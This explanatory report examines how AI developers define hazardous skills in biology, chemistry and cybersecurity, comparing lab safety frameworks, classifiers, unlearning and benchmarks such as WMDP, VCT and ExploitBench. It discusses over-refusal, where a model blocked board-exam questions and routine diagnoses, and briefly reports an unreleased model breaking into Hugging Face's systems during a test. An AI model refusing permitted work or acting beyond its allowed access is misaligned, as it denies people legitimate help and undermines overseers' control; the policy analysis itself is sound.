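# How Finely to Define Hazardous Skills When Restricting AI Models

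## What a hazardous-skill taxonomy is and what it decides

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series answer questions on almost any subject, including ones where a good answer could help someone do serious harm. Their developers therefore restrict some of what the models do in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To do this, they first need a hazardous-skill taxonomy, which is a list of the categories of skill or request that count as dangerous enough to restrict.

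Taxonomies differ in granularity, or how finely they divide skills into categories. One developer might restrict all of biology, and another only a single type of laboratory task. A coarse taxonomy takes useful help away from doctors, scientists and people who defend computer networks, while a fine one may let a dangerous request through. Developers and researchers disagree about how fine the categories should be, partly because they use one word for different things.

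### Dual use

The trouble starts with dual use, meaning knowledge or skills that serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on the toxins in snake venom. A model that helped with either kind of work would be helping someone handle something dangerous.

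Industry uses chlorine in bulk all over the world, and attackers have used it as a weapon, according to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone made, stored or used it for a purpose the treaty permits. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains this rule, known as the general purpose criterion. Inspectors and national declarations help in applying it, but an AI model usually has only the text of a request, and users can lie about their purpose.

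In cybersecurity, a programmer might ask a model to scan her own code for security flaws as routine maintenance. An intruder with a copy of the code would ask for the same scan. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that defenders can often use offensive skills too. It calls the resulting problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. The paper still argues that restrictions on capabilities are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted way to intervene exists. The dispute over how finely to define hazardous skills is largely about whether such a targeted intervention exists.

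### One list, three jobs

A taxonomy can set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Such thresholds usually depend on uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they could get from other available tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, separates a High level in biology and chemistry, where the model helps a novice pursue a known pathogen, from a Critical level, where it helps an expert pursue a novel one. A threshold applies to the model as a whole and doesn't determine which questions the model will answer.

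Benchmark designers instead use a taxonomy to define which responses a test counts as correct. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts 542 expert-written prompts into three sets. "Catastrophe Avoidance" holds 249 prompts on very narrow, very high-risk topics, and "Biomedical DURC" holds 149 on dual-use research of concern. Under the benchmark, a model should refuse both sets when a member of the general public asks, but always answer the remaining 144 prompts, "Related Biology". A model's score therefore depends on how SecureBio's experts classified the topics, and a developer who classifies them differently will score worse even if its safeguards work as designed.

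The taxonomy determines what a deployed model declines to do or never learns, and this is the use of it that users notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes a taxonomy of biological content that the company used both to train the model and to run its filters. The threshold that triggered it concerned novices who make and deploy known biological threats, but the blocked content was broader. It included any assistance that gives real uplift in designing or growing a self-replicating biological agent, and OpenAI acknowledged that this takes in work on vaccines and drugs. The threshold and the blocked content are not inconsistent, but a call for a narrower definition is incomplete unless it specifies which of the two should be narrower.

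The jobs also overlap. WMDP is an older set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Marshall and colleagues note that researchers use its biology questions both as a proxy for a model's capacity to help with misuse and as a target for removal. In the second use, the questions in effect define what a model should forget.

### The tools that apply it

Developers have four main tools for applying a taxonomy. In refusal training, they show the model examples of declining restricted requests until it declines similar ones on its own. A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. Anthropic trains its classifiers on a classifier constitution, the written rules that separate restricted from permitted content. Some Anthropic products respond to a flag with a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model instead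 of refusing it.

Data filtering leaves documents on a restricted subject out of the training data. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses selected knowledge.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it. Refusal training and classifiers mostly suppress a skill, leaving it in the model. Filtering and unlearning aim to remove it, although the same paper cites evidence that unlearned knowledge can leave traces and come back. This distinction affects how fine a taxonomy has to be. A developer can revise a classifier within weeks and run different versions for different customers. A document left out of the training data is missing for everyone who uses that model, including vaccine researchers, and putting it back requires expensive retraining. A badly drawn category therefore causes more lasting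 collateral loss when it is used for removal than for blocking. Collateral loss is the loss of beneficial skills or permitted uses along with the restricted ones.

### What "narrow" can mean

Width of subject is what most people have in mind. A category can cover biology, or virology, or one kind of task within virology. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that topic alone is too coarse a guide. They rate each request on five properties:

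- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how bad the attack would be
- how much expertise the answer contains
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

On the first of these, requests on the same topic can score differently. A request to check code for syntax errors scores zero, one to look for security flaws scores low, and one to find the flaws and also write attacks on them scores much higher.

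Two equally broad categories can also differ in how much practical detail they allow. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all weaponization requests, but on dual-use topics to withhold only detailed, actionable help and still give general explanations. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the aim as withholding enough detail to prevent misuse by novices. BioTIER similarly includes high-level or commonly known information about risky topics in its always-answer set. Such a policy covers many subjects but restricts only detailed help on them, so calling it simply "broad" or "narrow" leaves out this distinction.

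Severity of harm is independent of both. Linder and colleagues grade possible harm from negligible to catastrophic, considering how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. A developer can restrict a moderately detailed answer that could at worst lead to an epidemic, while permitting a very detailed one that could at worst lead to a defaced website.

Who is asking also matters. Anthropic, in a post on its cyber classifiers, describes security work that professionals do daily and that looks just like an attack. The difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which the text of a request can't establish. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different preambles, and all three models refused one and complied with the other. If changing the preamble can change the answer, stated purpose is poor evidence.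 Developers have turned instead to trusted access, which means looser restrictions for users whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists one such programme for life scientists and another for security teams. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological research tasks, treats acceptable risk as a sliding scale that depends on human values, and holds that an open consumer assistant and a platform for verified scientists should meet different standards.

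Some categories also change over time. In its cyber list, Anthropic classed finding software flaws as high risk if other widely available models could not find those flaws, and as low risk if they could. Any definition based on uplift changes in this way, because the same answer from the same model adds less to the existing danger as other tools improve.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous request that it lets through. In an early example of a false positive, Anderljung and Hazell found that the image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a prompt for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Developers sometimes define false positives more narrowly. Anthropic counts only cases where a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless request doesn't count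 if the company meant to block such requests.

As an invented example, suppose a model receives 100,000 biology requests. Of these, 95,000 are everyday questions about homework, symptoms or test results, 4,980 come from professionals doing dual-use work, and 20 come from people who mean harm. Of those 20, 15 are openly harmful and 5 look exactly like professional work. Suppose too that the classifier is perfect at sorting requests by content. It still files those 5 under dual-use work, because their content doesn't reveal the intent behind them.

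| What the developer blocks | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| All biology | 99,980 | 0 |
| Dual-use and openly harmful requests | 4,980 | 0 |
| Openly harmful requests only | 0 | 5 |

With a classifier this good, a developer would have no reason to block all of biology, since allowing the 95,000 everyday questions doesn't reduce safety. The choice is between the lower two rows, where the developer turns away 996 professionals for every disguised request it stops. Whether that tradeoff is justified depends on what the 5 people could do with their answers, which the table doesn't show, and on whether the developer can check who the professionals are. If it could verify all 4,980, and none of the 5 passed the same check, it could serve every professional and still stop all 5 disguised requests.

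Real classifiers make mistakes. Suppose that under the middle rule, the classifier misses 10% of what it should flag and wrongly flags 2% of everyday questions (these numbers are again invented). It then lets through 2 of the 20 harmful requests and blocks 6,382 harmless ones, of which 4,482 are professional and 1,900 are everyday. Everyday questions are so numerous that even a small error rate on them produces far more blocks than there are harmful requests.

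The developer can respond by making the classifier more sensitive. Suppose it then misses only 5% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 6% of everyday questions. One harmful request gets through instead of two, but the number of harmless requests blocked rises by 4,049 to 10,431. A developer who accepts this tradeoff is adding a safety margin by deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this practice for cybersecurity: a request has to look very clearly safe to pass, and a larger margin blocks more benign requests while missing fewer harmful ones.

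Errors also make the coarse rule somewhat more appealing, because "is this about biology?" is an easier question than "is this dangerous biology?". OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 used a separate step for each question. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged which of them contained restricted help. In testing, the fast classifier caught 96.0% of the biology conversations, and 73.7% of its flags were correct. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the restricted help, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. These are not error rates on ordinary traffic, and they are hard to compare because OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard material, including borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version. OpenAI said it had tuned for catching dangerous content, even if that sometimes meant blocking safe uses.

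The same tradeoff appears between successive models. When SecureBio ran BioTIER on OpenAI's safeguarded systems, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. The 17.1% that Astra didn't refuse may include both mistakes and requests that OpenAI's own taxonomy permits, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

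A fairly precise rule can block almost as much as a crude one if it is enforced with a wide enough safety margin. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, though its documents described the target as dual-use content that could help malicious actors. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused medical board-exam questions and routine diagnoses of inherited metabolic disease, but outside testing could not establish whether the documented classifier was responsible. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

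## How lab safety frameworks define the restricted domains

Anthropic could rewrite Fable 5's biology classifier without changing its safety framework, because the framework doesn't specify which requests the classifier must block. In a safety framework, a developer names the dangers it considers most serious and sets capability thresholds for them. Four of these frameworks have much in common. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version.

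All four companies define their thresholds by what a model could help someone achieve in the world, and none lists the questions a model must refuse.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, for "non-novel" weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and deploy it. The second, for novel weapons, concerns teams with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses it if such a team could use the model to take a new weapon from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise need to recruit one of the few hundred or so best specialists in the world. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

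OpenAI draws a similar line between its High level, where a model could help a novice create a known threat, and its Critical level, where it could help an expert create a novel one. A model also reaches Critical if it could be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention, even if that threat is an existing regulated agent.

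Google's "critical capability level" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together, without separating known weapons from novel ones. A model reaches that level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

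Meta starts from three outcomes it wants to prevent: people of low or moderate skill getting known weapons of medium impact, a highly skilled group getting high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones, and such a group developing a novel biological weapon. Meta is the only one of the four labs with a separate entry for skilled groups and weapons of a known kind. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a model that could guide a beginner through such work could presumably also help an expert.

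| Threshold | Who gets the help | Known or novel weapon | How much of the work | Baseline for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical training | Known | Making or obtaining, and deploying | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Novel | Design through deployment | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known | Creation | Tools available in 2021 |
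| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Novel, or regulated if the model works alone | Development, or the full engineering cycle | Not stated |
| Google, tracked and critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Either | Development, preparation or execution | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, first outcome | People of low or moderate skill | Known, medium impact | Substantial contribution to a scenario | A world without general-purpose AI |
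| Meta, second outcome | Highly skilled groups | Equivalent to known, high impact | Substantial contribution to a scenario | A world without general-purpose AI |
| Meta, third outcome | Highly skilled groups | Novel, biological only | Substantial contribution to a scenario | A world without general-purpose AI |

Most of these thresholds describe a large part of an operation, and Anthropic's two extend through deployment. They do little to settle how many steps of the operation a safeguard should block. Under the same threshold, a developer could try to stop the whole operation by withholding help with one essential step, or it could withhold help with every step, including those that ordinary laboratories carry out daily.

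### The "expanded set of potential use cases"

At the first of its two thresholds, Anthropic promises to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security for the model. These protections had a narrow scope when Anthropic introduced them in 2025. At the second threshold, the company promises protections at least as strong for an "expanded set of potential use cases", covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon.

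Crossing the second threshold therefore widens the taxonomy, even though that threshold is more demanding and fewer models will cross it. Experts can list in advance the information a person needs to make a known weapon, but they can't do this for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. A team designing a new weapon would need help with general research skills, many of which vaccine and drug developers also need. An AI developer that takes novel weapons seriously therefore has a reason to restrict more of biology, even if it wants its categories to be as fine as possible.

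The policy doesn't specify how much more or list the additional use cases. Anthropic does promise to identify the most concerning routes to such weapons and to give policymakers recommendations for early detection. Its separate recommendations for the whole industry set a higher standard for this threshold, under which even well-funded groups would be unlikely to get around a model's safeguards reliably. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

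The company has also changed how it describes the second danger. According to its online revision history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The current wording defines the threshold mainly by whether a model's help replaces scarce human expertise, rather than by who receives the help, as the 2025 wording did.

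A threshold based on how much a model would help a team may be closer to the real danger, but it's hard to test. An evaluator has to judge what a hypothetical team could do with and without the model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024, it had already replaced fixed tests, which it said might miss new risks or be too cautious, with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold.

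### The baseline for uplift

The companies that state a baseline for measuring uplift with these weapons choose a world with weaker AI or none. OpenAI compares its High level with the tools available in 2021. Google uses a world without generative AI, and Meta uses one without general-purpose AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023.

In a hypothetical case, a beginner succeeds at a dangerous project 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, 5% with the models other companies already offer, and 6% with a new model. The new model adds five percentage points over the 2021 tools but only one over its competitors. If every developer compared its model only with competitors' models, each could truthfully report a small contribution while the total risk kept rising. A fixed baseline such as 2021 prevents this because it includes the earlier increases.

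Competitors' models are considered at a later stage, when a company decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Google may take into account that another company's public model has the same capability with weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add less risk. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

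The same company can also use different baselines for different purposes. The baseline in Anthropic's cyber list moves with what other available models can do, so the list can permit more content as the rest of the industry advances. If a threshold is instead fixed to 2023, a model that has crossed it remains over it even as other models improve.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Google is the only one of the four to put nuclear and radiological weapons under the same threshold as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds were labeled CBRN, but the current ones name only chemical and biological weapons. Meta's framework also has a chemical and biological domain but no nuclear one.

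OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological capabilities as a "research category", which it studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal purposes, gives the reasons. Much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Fissile material and specialised equipment are also hard to get. The document has a section headed CBRN, but its thresholds for stronger safeguards describe only biological and chemical threats.

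Chemistry is in a somewhat similar position to nuclear physics, though less obviously. OpenAI promises safeguards against chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biology evaluations and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. A model's results on pathogens could therefore trigger chemical safeguards. Meta's outcome for novel weapons leaves chemistry out. Anthropic's includes it, but requires harm on the scale of COVID-19, which would be hard to cause with a chemical weapon. A category's name is thus a poor guide to what a developer measures under it.

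### Cybersecurity

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its table covers four things: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Anthropic still restricts cyber requests, using classifiers that sort them into four categories, so a developer evidently doesn't need a threshold in its framework to restrict a field. Anthropic says that its usage policy covers harms outside the framework and that separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond it.

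Google's cyber threshold is the least specific. A model reaches it if it provides enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. Google doesn't name the attacker, the target or the type of attack, and it tracks a lower level of capability for CBRN but not for cyber.

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

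Meta again names outcomes, and it uses the word "cybersecurity" broadly. The first outcome is an attack on a typically defended organisation that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, at much lower cost than before. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. The third is large-scale fraud and extortion, which the other three companies' thresholds don't mention. It requires quite different skills from the first two, and a model that refused every question about software flaws could still be good at it.

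Meta also publishes numbers for the first two outcomes. It first gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category of exercise, Meta rates it as moderate risk at most. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and doesn't deploy it before running more realistic tests. Meta confirms the high rating only if the model reliably succeeds on hard tests, such as getting through a simulated corporate network without setting off standard alarms.

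With these cut-offs, Meta's first decision requires little judgement. But someone still has to judge later whether a flaw the model has exploited could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical definition to a real model, Astra, for the first time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary and said only that Astra "may" qualify. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded on 1 September that it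 did, and *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the release two days later.

OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have been trained on some of that material, OpenAI built a private version with 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and it found new flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

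This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but it is less clear whether it satisfies the definition. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples come from a browser, a browser component and an operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but it still had to decide how far to generalise. Its summary of the finding is also a little looser than its definition, since it describes the model as working without a person guiding each step rather than "without human intervention".

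OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some evaluations can show a model is below a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". When the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. So Astra had stronger safeguards during the 25 days between the first announcement and the conclusion, despite the vague definition. OpenAI tightened security and paused activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

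OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, though it's hard to say how much of this delay came from the threshold. OpenAI was also responding to a second event at about the same time, when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

A developer can work with a vague threshold because it assesses only a handful of models a year and can spend weeks on each. A classifier has to judge each request immediately, and blocking every doubtful one would require a very wide safety margin. Vagueness like that in OpenAI's definition of Critical would therefore be a much bigger problem in a rule about which questions Astra answers.

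OpenAI's response to a model crossing the Critical threshold was less settled than the threshold itself. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI decided on its response in August 2026, while the model was under development, continuing some training under stricter controls and pausing the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's account of the planned changes focuses on monitoring, alignment and security during training, and doesn't mention finer categories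 of skill.

### Categories fixed by law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) now place some limits on which domains a developer can choose. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

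To comply, OpenAI covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are as coarse as any in the voluntary frameworks, and coarser in one respect, because they put nuclear and biological weapons back in one category. The legal document also sets a much lower bar for severity. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

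A developer could meet a legal duty to assess cyber offence without deciding which cyber requests to restrict. OpenAI's legal tiers for cyber and CBRN largely repeat the High and Critical definitions from its older framework, with examples added.

### From a threshold to a refused request

The release of Astra shows how much a threshold leaves the developer to decide. In wording close to the Critical definition, OpenAI required its safeguards to stop malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems and from carrying out whole attacks on well-defended targets. The restrictions users meet are broader. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported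 that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own vulnerabilities.

OpenAI also sets different boundaries for different users. It applies one set of restrictions to ordinary users and a broader set to accounts it considers higher-risk. A small group of testers received access for advanced security work first, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow. All of these groups use a model that is Critical under the same definition, so the definition can't determine where each group's boundary lies.

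The other companies keep similar discretion. Google promises to tailor its safeguards to each risk and use case. Meta recognises that offensive and defensive cyber work are hard to separate cleanly, and says it will invest in "careful policy scoping" to reduce over-blocking and offer some capabilities to trusted customers. A security professional or virologist cannot tell from these statements what a model will refuse.

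Meta gives one example of a finer line, for biology, which it borrows from SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark. In this example, a model above moderate risk must refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the test before release, and to at least 40% under each of a range of typical attempts to get around its refusals. SecureBio's classification of topics would therefore help decide whether Meta can release a model. On the refusal rates that SecureBio measured, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall short of the 80% threshold and GPT-6 Astra would clear it, though Meta's scoring may differ because it also accepts safe answers that aren't refusals. The example sets no minimum for the harmless questions a model should answer, so a model that refused everything about biology would pass.

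## What the benchmarks count as hazardous

Developers have to estimate whether a model crosses a threshold, because they can't watch someone build a weapon to find out. Part of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that they can give to any model. Each benchmark's writers decide what to include, so each benchmark has its own taxonomy, and a model can look dangerous under one taxonomy but not another.

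### WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and influential set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, though the set has no nuclear or radiological section.

| Field | Questions | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Dual-use virology; bioweapons and bioterrorism; reverse genetics and easy editing; enhanced potential pandemic pathogens; viral vector research; expanding access |
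| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Background knowledge; reconnaissance; weaponization and vulnerability discovery; exploitation; post-exploitation |
| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge; synthesis; sourcing and procurement; purification; analysis and verification; deployment mechanisms; bypass mechanisms; miscellaneous |

The subcategories vary a lot in size. More than 60% of the cyber questions cover weaponization and vulnerability discovery, which Li and colleagues think is often the hardest part of an attack. Only 20 questions cover reconnaissance. In chemistry, nearly a third of the questions test general knowledge of the materials.

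Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels of hazard and wrote questions about the middle one, because publishing questions about the most dangerous facts would have helped attackers. In biology, the lowest level is textbook knowledge such as what mitochondria do, the middle level includes expert virology, and the highest is knowledge of biological weapons themselves. Each question covers a precursor or component of the knowledge that worried them, or something closely related to it.

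Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The project dropped any question an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists then looked for sensitive content in every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the questions against US export controls.

This design makes a low score more informative than a high one. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

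WMDP also counts some useful knowledge as hazardous. It has 228 questions about viral vectors, which carry gene therapies into cells, because Li and colleagues judged that wide public access to this knowledge has little value and could do harm. A gene therapy developer might well disagree. Li and colleagues also say that their material on reverse genetics and expanding access is mainly knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. Much of that material would not count as hazardous under a definition based on uplift.

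They checked whether the middle level can stand in for the highest one. They had withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions, and an open model, Zephyr-7B, scored about as well on those as on the public ones. The two scores also stayed close after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on more sensitive questions of the same kind, although it comes from a single small model. It doesn't show that a person could put the answers to use.

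### Practical skill in virology

WMDP mostly tests what a model knows. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers only virology and tests whether a model can help when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, the original version had 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3, the best model in 2025, scored 43.8%.

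VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a question can be about ordinary laboratory work. Its creators still argue that expert-level troubleshooting of highly dual-use methods "should itself be considered a highly dual-use technology". On this view, a skill can be hazardous even if every question that tests it is harmless.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives VCT scores for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reflection used the 107 questions in the current version of VCT that don't need images. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

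A related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), focuses more closely on dangerous work. Its 100 questions also concern laboratory methods and troubleshooting, but with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. SecureBio, which developed the test, reports that a score of 31% is better than the median expert's score on questions in their own area.

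### General laboratory skill

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers a much wider range of biology and wasn't designed to measure danger, but developers use it in risk assessments. Its parts include ProtocolQA, in which a model has to find the error in an altered laboratory protocol, and SeqQA, which tests routine work with biological sequences. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses the risks of a coding model, includes both alongside VCT and HPCT.

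In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) consider VCT much more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. They point out that the errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol. They think WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz.

A newer version, *LABBench2* (2026), requires models to give open-ended answers and to work with files or search for information. Across models and types of task, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench. The subject matter is much the same, so a model's apparent skill in biology depends heavily on how realistic the task is.

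### Chemistry

Chemistry has far fewer tests. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions cover explosives as well as chemical weapons, and they are the only chemistry benchmark in Reflection's assessment of chemical weapons risk. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. GPT-4 scored 64.7% in 2024, which is better than at least one model from 2026. Reflection's method probably explains part of this, because it scored each model's immediate preference among the four answer letters without letting it reason first.

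All five of Anthropic's automated tests for chemical and biological weapons cover biology. For chemistry, Anthropic relies on red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Anthropic had no score from an automated chemical weapons test to compare with these conflicting opinions. It does run an organic chemistry benchmark, but it reports the results with the model's useful scientific abilities.

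Li and colleagues used their chemistry questions only to measure models' knowledge, because they weren't sure that removing it would be worth the loss of general ability.

### Cybersecurity

A cyber test can resemble a real attack much more closely, because a developer can build a realistic target out of software. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, are among the simpler tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that these exercises reflect only limited aspects of real cyber threats.

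Other tests use real software or whole simulated operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists five of these: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Opus 5 did better overall than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. It had improved at finding software flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A single cyber score would hide that difference, and WMDP puts both skills under one heading.

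The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own is also growing fast. The UK institute reported in May 2026 that it was doubling every few months.

| Benchmark | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary | Latest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Knowledge related to biological weapons | The most sensitive facts; laboratory work | 82.2% (GPT-4, 2024) |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowledge related to each stage of an attack | Carrying out an attack | 55.3% (GPT-4, 2024) |
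| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge related to chemical weapons and explosives | The most sensitive facts; multi-step tasks | 58.6–78.2% (13 open models, 2026) |
| VCT, text questions | Troubleshooting in virology | Explicitly hazardous material; hands-on skill | Up to 56.4% (13 open models, 2026) |
| HPCT | Laboratory methods for pathogens of concern | Hands-on skill | 48.3–61% (13 open models, 2026) |
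| LABBench2 | General biology research | Any focus on dangerous uses | 26–46% below LAB-Bench (2026) |
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | The rest of an operation | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |

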